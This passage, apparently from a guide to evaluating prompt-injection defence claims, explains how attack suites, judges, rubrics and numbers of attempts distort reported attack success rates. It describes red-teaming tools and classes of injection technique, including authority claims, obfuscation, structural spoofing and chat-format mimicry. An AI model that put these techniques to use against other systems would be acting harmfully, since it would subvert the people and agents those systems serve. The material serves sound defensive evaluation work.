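| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But the test was small, and PISmith and RL-Hammer differed by more than two tasks in only one row. On the Llama model, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows are little evidence of the effect of size. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore apply to known weak spots rather than typical tasks.

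PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and produced the strongest defence in every row, so size alone isn't the problem either. He and colleagues think that variety explains the difference. They used a language model to describe the strategies in each collection, then graded how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off early at about 0.2 out of 1 and PISmith's stagnated or declined, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. This fits the explanation, but Help Net Security notes that nobody has checked the grading against human judgment and that the researchers don't claim narrow coverage is the only cause. The collections also differed in how the tools sampled their attacks.

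A separate experiment cited by Damianakis and Psounis gives the explanation some support. Other researchers added machine-generated attacks, most of which followed one of two templates, to a model's training. The ASR on an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

These experiments concern attacks used for training, but they are also relevant to a vendor's claim to have tested a product against thousands of successful attacks. If most of those attacks reword a few tricks, a module can score well by learning to recognise only those tricks. Help Net Security therefore recommends asking how many distinct techniques the testing covered.

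### Missing techniques

To count techniques, a tester needs an agreed list of them. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), offers one called PIAtlas. It sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Most attacks belong to several classes.

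The two researchers had a language model label 8,663 attack templates from public sources, and one of them checked a sample of 300 by hand. The table shows what share of the templates in four collections belong to each class:

| Class | What the attacker alters | ASB (2,000 templates) | AgentDojo (36) | CyberSecEval (154) | LLMail-Inject (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 100% | 100% | 92% | 99% |
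| Structural spoofing | where the text seems to come from | 40% | 94% | 13% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | how easily a filter can read it | 0% | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 0% | 89% | 27% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | the role or situation | 0% | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Output coercion | the form of the answer | 0% | 0% | 14% | 12% |

The number of templates is a poor guide to their variety. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 2,000 templates, but they repeat the same 400 tool names in different wrappers and cover only two classes of attack. AgentDojo covers four classes with 36 templates. Neither benchmark includes scenario framing or output coercion, so a module could stop every attack in both without having been tested against those two. Meta's LlamaFirewall result is based on even less variety, since it used a single AgentDojo template.

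LLMail-Inject is a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and revised their attempts in response to its defences. Obfuscation appears in 69% of the templates sampled from it, compared with 5% of those from the thirteen ordinary benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that such benchmarks neglect the methods attackers use against a live defence. This evidence comes from a single competition and shows mainly what people tried, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other competition reached their goal. Even so, it is hard to justify including so little obfuscation in a suite for testing filters, because it is the class of attack aimed most directly at them.

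A capable automated attacker doesn't necessarily try a wide variety of attacks. In a Google test that Damianakis and Psounis describe, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently missed much of that weakness.

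AutoPI, the attack tool that the two researchers built around PIAtlas, is meant to prevent this. For each scenario, it has a language model write one injection for every sub-technique, and then rework the failures with feedback from a judge. The researchers measure coverage as the share of techniques that produce at least one success, and report it next to the ASR per goal. They ran AutoPI and other attackers on AgentDojo against the model Qwen3.6-35B:

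| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | ASR per goal |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 5 | 10.4% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, reworking the fixed attack only | 20 | 68.2% |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 42.9% |

Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep but used ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority. If a vendor built its suite from those injections, a module that did little more than detect claims of authority could appear nearly perfect.

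AutoPI's lead in coverage comes partly from how the researchers measure it, because they generate AutoPI's attacks from the same list of techniques that they use to count coverage. They labelled every attacker's successes by the same procedure, using only the text, and also compared the attackers at 98 successes each. In that comparison, AutoPI's full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On a measure of text diversity that doesn't use the list, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over all scenarios, and AutoPI led only on those that the fixed attack hadn't broken. So AutoPI probably finds a wider range of attacks, but by a smaller margin than 31 to 22 suggests.

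Measuring coverage can also change how a defence module is judged. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, which counts each combination of consequence, attack method and environment as a separate vulnerability. Of three defences, PI-Guard lowered the ASR most, but it removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

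That last finding may be less serious than it sounds. Coverage counts a technique as working after a single success, whether it succeeds nine times in ten or once in a thousand, so it doesn't change when a module makes an attack succeed much less often without eliminating it. Coverage also tends to rise as the tester makes more attempts. A buyer needs both coverage and ASR, preferably in a table showing the ASR for each technique with and without the module.

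Any taxonomy has gaps. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how an injection reaches the model, such as through an email or hidden text on a web page, and Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that many publicly disclosed attacks worked because of how they were delivered. A suite could therefore cover all 34 techniques but deliver every one through the same channel. The researchers call their six classes a heuristic and set out conditions for adding more. They also reviewed 44 earlier classification schemes and found that no two classified the construction of attacks in the same way. One lists 29 techniques and another five, so a vendor that claims to cover every known technique should say which list it used.

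A benchmark with a tick for every attack class may still need checking. Agent-SafetyBench appears to cover all six PIAtlas classes, but 20 of its 24 templates are jailbreaks aimed at a model's safety training. The other four are real injections, and they all belong to one class, so most of the benchmark's apparent variety is irrelevant to a buyer worried about prompt injection.

### Overlap with the module's training data

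A filter trained on an attack may recognise it by wording alone. If the suite contains the same attack, the score partly measures memorisation and will overstate how well the filter handles new attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks beat the baseline, and 800 of them were in the filter's training data. The filter stops 95% of those 800 and 60% of the other 200. The vendor can report that it stops 88%, but 60% is a better estimate of how it will perform against new attacks.

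Training and test data can overlap by accident because public benchmarks borrow from one another. The thirteen ordinary benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled have 5,222 templates when counted separately but only 4,663 distinct ones, so several hundred entries repeat templates from another benchmark. A vendor could train on one public dataset, test on another, and still test partly on its training data.

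Overlap can also arise more subtly, without training on the suite. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* argues that vendors may truthfully deny training on a well-known benchmark but still have made sure their product does well on it. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from doubts about guardrails, and it doesn't measure how common the practice is. Still, every time a developer adjusts a threshold and keeps the setting that scores best on the suite, that choice builds some information about the suite into the product.

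Mindgard advises buyers to ask which datasets trained the classifier and whether they overlap with the test benchmarks. Comparing files easily reveals exact copies, but rewordings are harder to find, so it is safer to test with attacks that someone else collected after the vendor froze the module. As comparable precautions, He and colleagues trained on one benchmark, tested on two others with different user tasks and attack goals, and excluded from the test the few AgentDojo attacks they had used to prepare the model.

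The effect of overlap has to be measured in each case, and it can be too small to see. Damianakis and Psounis tested a version of the attack tool PIMiner on a second benchmark after it had learned its strategies on 20 of that benchmark's 41 scenarios. It broke 7 of those 20 and 9 of the 21 it hadn't seen, so it did slightly worse on the familiar ones. These numbers are very small and concern an attacker instead of a filter. But the researchers published separate results for the unseen scenarios, which lets readers check the effect of overlap, and a vendor could do the same.

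### Test items that aren't harmful

Some suites count a harmless answer as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in the 160-request benchmark they used in their resampling experiment. Its creators wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories, drawing on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and counted every fulfilled request as a breach.

Models fulfilled a suspiciously large share of these requests without any jailbreak. The rate ranged from 31% to 52% across the models tested and reached 80% to 94% in certain categories. Adult content was one category with very high rates, and its requests included questions about how subscription websites charge customers and how to use dating apps. An ordinary answer to these doesn't violate any reasonable reading of the policies.

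The reviewers then checked all ten requests in the "political activities" category against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that fulfilling one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. Many of the requests asked whether the model could help with campaign material but didn't give the details needed to write it. Llama 3 responded to some by asking for more information, and it refused the one request the reviewers considered a clear violation.

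The benchmark's creators reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Their verdicts also involve judgment, especially on the seven borderline requests, where the answer depends largely on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a campaign. But even if all seven counted as violations, two of the ten items would still be invalid.

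For a buyer, the danger is that such items reward a module for blocking legitimate use. Suppose a suite has 60 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. The unprotected model fulfils 20 of the harmful requests and all 40 harmless ones, so its recorded ASR is 60%. Two vendors test their modules on it:

| | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests fulfilled | Recorded ASR | Advertised reduction | Real reduction |
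|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 20 | 40 | 60% | – | – |
| Crude module | 15 | 4 | 19% | 68% | 25% |
| Precise module | 5 | 40 | 45% | 25% | 75% |

The crude module blocks 36 harmless requests and stops only five harmful ones, but its advertised reduction is much larger. A better judge won't fix this if it is told to check whether the model complied, because the model did comply. Someone has to read the requests, decide which would violate a written policy if fulfilled, and remove the rest before the test. A buyer without time to read a whole suite can learn a lot from 50 items chosen at random.

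### When a narrow suite is the right one

A suite can be useful even if it covers only some techniques. Developers need regression tests, which rerun old attacks after each update to check that earlier fixes still work. These tests should use attacks the module has already learned to stop, so overlap with its training data is intentional. If the ASR rises from zero to 5%, something has broken. An ASR that stays at zero shows that the old fixes still hold, but tells developers nothing about new attacks.

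A narrow suite also suits a narrow threat model. A company that wants to know whether outsiders can use email to extract customer records doesn't need test items about political campaigning, but it does need items that attempt the theft in several ways, since attackers can pursue the same goal with many techniques.

Sometimes a test of a single technique is enough. ChatInject, one of the five attacks that He and colleagues ran, imitates the formatting that separates turns in a chat. If a firm's attackers had been using that method, PromptGuard's drop from 46.2% to 0.2% on ChatInject would be more relevant to the firm than its average over all five attacks. The vendor could fairly advertise a reduction of more than 99% if the claim named the technique.

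## How an attack is judged to have succeeded

Even a well-chosen suite gives a misleading score if the judge mislabels the results. The labels depend on the kind of judge and on the rubric, the written rule for what counts as success.

### Kinds of judge

A keyword rule is the cheapest judge to run. It might search each response for common refusal phrases and record a successful attack if it finds none. It always gives the same text the same label, but it counts a refusal in unexpected words as a success and can miss a response that apologises and then gives the harmful answer. Erez and colleagues found that 82% of garak's built-in judges are rules of this general type.

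A model judge handles paraphrase much better, but its labels vary with the model and the wording of the rubric, and style can mislead it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model judges, cites an experiment in which starting a response with an apology, as block messages often do, shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

Testers usually check the other judges against human reviewers, who are slow and expensive and also make mistakes. For the same audit, hired labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

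If the target is an agent, the tester can ignore what the model wrote and check the final state of the system, such as whether the file was sent or the record deleted. This is the most direct evidence available for attack goals that leave a trace, as long as the tester checks for the right trace.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use. The user's own task often required the same tool, such as a database query, so an agent that ignored the attack and did its job could count as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (three runs).

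The same benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks to the agent but still counted them as attempts. With a correct final-state check, undelivered attacks would look like successful defences.

Shaw's paper is a single-author preprint about one benchmark, so the size of the error may not be typical, but the error isn't unique. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that Agent Security Bench counts any use of the attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless. Their filter lowered the ASR on that benchmark from 68.75% to 16.33%, and they attribute what remained to these harmless calls. That explanation favors their filter, but a reader with the logs could check it.

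The log should also show why an attack failed. Shaw's replacement test system records blocked actions separately from actions the agent never attempted, so the module gets credit only for those it blocked.

### Where the rubric draws the line

Suppose the email assistant from the first section faces 100 attempts to get a confidential file to an outsider. The tester runs them without a module, and again with a module that inspects outgoing mail:

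| Outcome | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant refused | 40 | 40 |
| Assistant didn't refuse, but left the file closed | 20 | 20 |
| Assistant opened the file, but it stayed in the firm | 10 | 28 |
| File left the firm | 30 | 12 |

In 8 of the last 12 cases, the module raised an alert but didn't stop the message. These outcomes support very different claims:

| What counts as success | Score without | Score with | Relative reduction |
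|---|---|---|---|
| Anything but a refusal | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Assistant opened the file | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Half a point for opening it, one point for a leak | 35 | 26 | 26% |
| File left the firm | 30 | 12 | 60% |
| File left the firm without an alert | 30 | 4 | 87% |

The natural criterion here is whether the attack's intended action was completed, because the firm wants to keep the file from leaving. Counting any response other than a refusal as a successful attack would completely hide the benefit of a useful module. It could also overstate the benefit of a module that makes the assistant refuse more attacks that would have failed anyway.

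For a jailbreak, the stricter criterion is usually whether the response contains usable harmful content. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* graded responses from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. A 3 meant partial compliance, with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. The content didn't have to work, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. This rubric is sensible for a company that doesn't want its chatbot to be seen helping criminals, but a company worried about what criminals could do with the answers needs a narrower one.

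With partial credit, different outcomes can produce the same total. A score of 26 could mean 26 leaks, or 52 opened files and no leaks. Severity weights can also change the result. Suppose 10 of the 30 leaked files were payroll records, worth five points each, and the other 20 were meeting notes, worth one each. The baseline score is then 70. If the 12 files that still leak include all 10 payroll records, the score falls only to 52, a reduction of 26%. If all 12 are meeting notes, it falls to 12, a reduction of 83%. The weights may be reasonable, but a buyer should also see the unweighted counts.

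If the module flags an attack but doesn't stop it, whether that counts as a defence depends on what a flag does in the product. An early flag is a real defence if it halts the agent before the next action. But if the flag only puts a note in an analyst's queue, a stolen file is gone before anyone reads the note. Meta's LlamaFirewall test counted a flag at any point in a run as a defence. The fairest solution is to report stopped and flagged attacks separately.

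### Same responses, different judge

In a March 2026 study, Erez and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters when nothing else changes. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. With up to 100 attack inputs per category and three runs per model, they collected about 23,000 responses. Every response got one label from garak's default judge for that category, usually a rule, and another from Grok-4.1, a language model using a general rubric.

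The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the responses in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

Disagreement between judges on individual responses doesn't always change the ASR. If two judges each mark 10 of 100 responses as successes, with no overlap, they disagree on 20% of the labels but produce the same ASR. The ASR changes only to the extent that one judge marks more successes than the other.

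To find out which judge was more accurate, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 disputed categories. Grok matched its labels 89% of the time and garak's default judges 72%, although the default judges did better in four categories. These figures, which the paper calls accuracy, measure agreement with another language model. Two language models may well make the same mistakes in cases that a keyword rule would get right.

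To check GPT-5.2's judgements, the study's first author labelled 200 responses, and GPT-5.2 agreed on 93% of them. It wrongly recorded ten successes and missed four. This supports using GPT-5.2 as a rough reference overall, but with 25 categories, there were only eight responses per category, too few to show whether it was reliable in any one of them. Seven of its ten false successes came from two categories.

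The study's finding that reported scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction is a calculated bound, not an observed shift. The researchers took the share of responses in a category on which two judges, Grok and GPT-5.2, disagreed, and drew a band of that size on either side of the attack success rate (ASR). The score would move by the full amount only if every disagreement went the same way. The 33-point figure is not a firm maximum, since the paper's breakdown shows about 40% disagreement for one category. The band also leaves out garak's default judges, which disagreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did.

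### How judge errors enter the score

A short formula shows why a valid comparison needs equal judge error rates on both systems, even if the same judge scores both.

Let $a$ be the true success rate. The judge's hit rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-alarm rate, or FPR, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes. (This has nothing to do with the module's own false alarms on harmless traffic.) A share $a$ of all attempts really succeed, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of these. The remaining $1-a$ fail, and the judge mislabels a fraction FPR of them. The expected score is the sum of the two:

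$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still score them differently. In their example, half of the attacks succeed on each system, and the judge labels 80% of responses correctly on each. But its errors on one system are mostly misses, which gives an expected ASR of 46%, while its errors on the other are mostly false alarms, which gives 60%. So a vendor's assurance that its judge is "80% accurate" on both systems doesn't establish that their scores are comparable.

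A module can create this kind of difference by changing how failed attacks look. Suppose that 30% of attempts succeed on the baseline. When an attack fails, the model often discusses the request at length before declining, and the judge mistakes one such failure in five for a success. The vendor's module recognises the hopeless attacks and answers them with a short, standard block message, which the judge rarely misreads. It stops none of the attacks that work:

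| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 30% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 41% |
| With the module | 30% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 28% |

The baseline score of 41% consists of 27% real successes and 14% false alarms. With the module, every attack that worked before still works, but false alarms fall to 1.4%. This lowers the score to 28.4%, so the vendor can report 31% fewer successful attacks.

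Judging errors can also make a good module appear to make things slightly worse. A keyword rule that doesn't recognise the module's block message may record a blocked attack as a success. If the module halves the true success rate from 30% to 15%, but the judge's FPR rises from 0.02 to 0.20, the expected ASR goes from 28% to 31%.

If TPR and FPR are the same for both systems, the formula simplifies:

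$$E[A_0] - E[A_1] = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(a_0 - a_1)$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the two measured scores, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the true rates. As long as TPR is higher than FPR, such a judge can't turn no gain into an apparent gain, but it does make a real one look smaller. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, a module that cuts the true rate from 30% to 3% would lower the expected ASR from 41% to 22%. A real reduction of 90% would look like one of 46%.

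False alarms distort results most when few attacks succeed, because there are more failures to mislabel. In Shaw's recordings, the faulty scorer marked 53 of 255 failed attacks as successes, a false positive rate of 21%. Only three attacks had actually succeeded, so about 95% of the recorded successes were false alarms.

There is good evidence that a judge's error rates vary from system to system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often labelled Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench judge, a widely used classifier, labelled 45% of responses correctly when Llama-3.1-8B answered plain harmful requests and 58% when a larger Gemma model did. The researchers had balanced the sample between harmful and harmless responses, so guessing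 would have scored 50%.

The audit probably makes judges look worse than an ordinary test would, because its 6,642 human labels cover only responses that a first judge had marked as harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The human labellers agreed with the first judge on only 1,437 of the responses, or 22% (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). The audit didn't test protective modules, but the researchers expect that some defences, such as those that make a model answer an attack with gibberish, would confuse judges further.

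### Correcting for judge error

The basic remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses from both the run with the module and the run without it, ideally without knowing which run a response came from. The sample must include responses the judge marked as failed attacks, or the labelers won't find the successes it missed. The vendor can then publish the judge's true and false positive rates for each run, along with the number of labels behind them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each system for the same reason.

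If the error rates are known, anyone can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Statisticians developed this correction for medical screening tests in the 1970s, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges. In the invented case, the corrected attack success rate is (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 30% without the module and (0.284 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 30% with it, so the apparent gain disappears.

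Labelling only baseline responses saves money, but applying their error rates to both arms can mislead. In this example, it would give (0.284 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 12% for the module. The vendor would then report a 60% reduction, from 30% to 12%, for a module that stopped no attacks. The uncorrected scores would have shown a 31% reduction, so correcting them this way is worse than leaving them uncorrected.

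Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, though on exam questions rather than attacks. In biology, one model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other. In the raw scores from two judges, it was 12 to 13 points behind, and after correction with shared error rates, it was 22 to 33 points behind. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were roughly 100 points wide. The judges could barely distinguish the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, so TPR − FPR was close to zero, and dividing by it magnified every error. Fiedler advises reporting TPR − FPR for each system with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim when the difference is small.

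The correction also needs many human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that marks 90% of correct answers as correct and 70% of incorrect ones as incorrect needs about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. That assumes a raw score of 30% and an unlimited number of judged responses. A vendor would need about 200 labels for each arm. With 200 attempts and 100 labels, split evenly between real successes and failures, their formula gives the invented baseline as 30%, plus or minus about 16 points. The module's arm can be even harder to correct, because if only 5% of attacks succeed, a random sample of 100 responses contains about five real successes, far too few for a reliable TPR.

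Adding judges isn't a dependable substitute for human labels. In the garak study, a majority vote of three models matched the reference 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

No correction can make up for a poor rubric, since the human labels are only as meaningful as the rule the labellers follow.

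Sometimes it is better not to use a model judge at all. Lee and colleagues compare two ways to use a fixed number of human labels: correcting the judge, or ignoring it and calculating the success rate directly from the labelled responses. By their formula, if a judge recognises successes and failures equally well, correction gives the more precise estimate only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time when half of the attacks succeed, and about 96% of the time when 5% do. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots was good enough, though one was on a second benchmark. For a test with 200 attempts in each of two arms, it may be simpler to have people read all 400 responses.

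## Number of attempts and chance variation

The gap between the ASR per goal and the ASR per attempt depends on $k$, the number of attempts the attacker gets at each goal. Both rates are estimates from a limited number of attempts, so part of any measured gain may be due to chance.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose every attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $k$ in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The attacker reaches the goal unless all $k$ attempts fail, so

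$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a module cuts $p$ from 5% to 1%, the gain depends heavily on $k$:

| Attempts per goal | ASR per goal without the module | ASR per goal with the module | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 40 | 87.1% | 33.1% | 62% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 36% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | under 1% |

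A vendor who prefers to report relative reductions would test with one attempt. In percentage points, the same module looks best at about 40 attempts, where the gain is 54 points, compared with 4 points at one attempt and less than 1 point at 500.

In every row, the module raises the average number of attempts per success from 20 to 100. How much that helps depends on how easily the attacker can keep trying. Someone who has to email a particular employee may get only a few tries before anyone notices, but a script can send 500 messages to a public chatbot in an afternoon unless the operator limits or suspends accounts. The threat model should therefore specify a number of attempts, and the vendor should report the ASR per goal at that number.

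The two rates can be far apart in large tests. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, held a public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specified ways. The ASR per attempt ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, but every model failed many times on each of the 44 behaviours. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The formula also doesn't strictly apply here, because contestants could learn from their failed attempts.

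The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates for a newer model under attack by Shade, an automated attack tool. In areas including cyberattacks and prompt injection, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Shade explores many unproductive paths by design, which lowers its ASR per attempt without making the model safer. A vendor could get the same effect by accident if its attack tool wasted more attempts on the protected system than on the baseline.

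The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't. Many filters give the same text the same verdict every time, so an attacker who resends a blocked message 500 times is blocked every time and has to change the wording to get a new chance. But attackers who learn between attempts do better than the formula predicts (the next section covers them).

### When some goals never succeed

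The formula also assumes that all goals are equally hard. Suppose that a second module puts 80% of the goals completely out of reach, perhaps by removing the tool that the attacks need, and leaves $p$ at 5% for the rest. Its ASR per attempt is 1%, the same as the first module's. If $z$ is the share of goals that never succeed, then

$$\text{ASR per goal within } k \text{ attempts} = (1-z)\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

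| Attempts per goal | No module | Every goal at 1% | 80% of goals out of reach, the rest at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 19.9% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

The second module's curve levels off at 20%, so its relative reduction stays at 80% however many attempts the attacker makes. A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish the two modules, but they would give very different protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

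It is hard to prove that a goal is out of reach. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the ASR per goal after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts at each request. They ran three automated jailbreak tools against two models on 159 harmful requests, using two judges.

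The simplest method is to estimate $p$ separately for each request and apply the formula. This assigns zero chance of success to any request that resisted all 100 attempts, and its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted 77% when the actual figure was 93%. The researchers' method fits a smooth distribution of difficulty across all the requests, which allows for some very small but nonzero chances, and its average error was 1.7 points. But the basic version of this method assumes that every request will eventually succeed, so it could exaggerate the long-run risk for a module that makes some goals impossible to achieve.

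Using one average $p$ for all goals overestimates how many goals attackers will achieve, which is the opposite of the simplest method's error. If half the goals have a $p$ of 10% and the other half are impossible, the average is 5%. The formula then predicts that attackers will achieve 99% of goals within 100 attempts, but the true figure is 50%.

Differences in difficulty can also reverse a ranking as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization had a lower ASR on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks. The random attack was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts its ASR was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Feng and colleagues compared attacks, but the ranking of two modules could reverse in the same way. If a vendor publishes results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, a buyer may be able to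 see such a reversal.

### Comparisons with unequal attempts

The jailbreak comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise for mixing two kinds of ASR shows how large the effect can be. The paper introduced a method called Generation Exploitation and reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to the Llama 2 13B Chat model, against 31% for an established attack called GCG. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings for the model's randomness, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model chose the most promising one, and a judge decided whether it was a success. GCG refined its attack on each request over 500 steps but then collected only one response.

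If each response has even a 1% chance of success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success. The 58-point lead therefore doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, by trying 392 of the 500 versions it produced along the way.

They also repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely. A vendor that changes the model's randomness setting while installing its module could therefore change the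 ASR per goal while hardly affecting the ASR per attempt.

Their experiment with the Llama 2 7B Chat model, in which unaltered requests succeeded 83% of the time within 50 responses, was meant as a check on jailbreaks. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each on the same requests and model. The best reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. Repeating the unaltered request therefore did nearly as well as the best method, although the judges weren't identical. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the 83% figure is dated, but the control still applies. Anyone who reports a best-of-50 score should also report what 50 plain requests achieve.

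Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran such a control on the same old model with 50 requests, at a common default setting. With one response per request, no request succeeded. With 100 responses per request, a keyword judge counted all 50 requests as successes and a model judge counted 25. Some of these responses were incoherent or off topic.

More attempts create more opportunities for judge errors as well as real successes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and those errors are independent, then after 100 attempts per goal it will record at least one false success for about 63% of the goals that were never achieved. If this happens both with and without the module, both scores rise towards 100% and a useful module can look worthless. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including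 the step that selects the best response, and using the same number of responses for both sides of a comparison.

A tester with detailed logs can sometimes repair an unequal comparison afterwards. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, compares one group of attacks that has at most three attempts per case with another that has up to 15. To equalize them, the researchers calculate how often a random draw of the same number of attempts from each group would contain a success. For a goal with $n$ recorded attempts and $c$ successes, the chance that $k$ of them, drawn at random, include at least one success is

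$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 15 attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random draw of three of those attempts includes at least one success is 37%. A tester can average this chance over all goals and compare the result with the score of a system that got only three attempts per goal. The method doesn't work if the attacker stopped at the first success or revised each attempt in response to the last, because a random draw would then not resemble a real series of three attempts.

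### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

An attacker can also persist within one conversation, by rephrasing a refused request or building up to it gradually. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report from May 2026, tested 15 commercial models both ways. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the team ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all, or about 466 per model. The table shows seven of the models:

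| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
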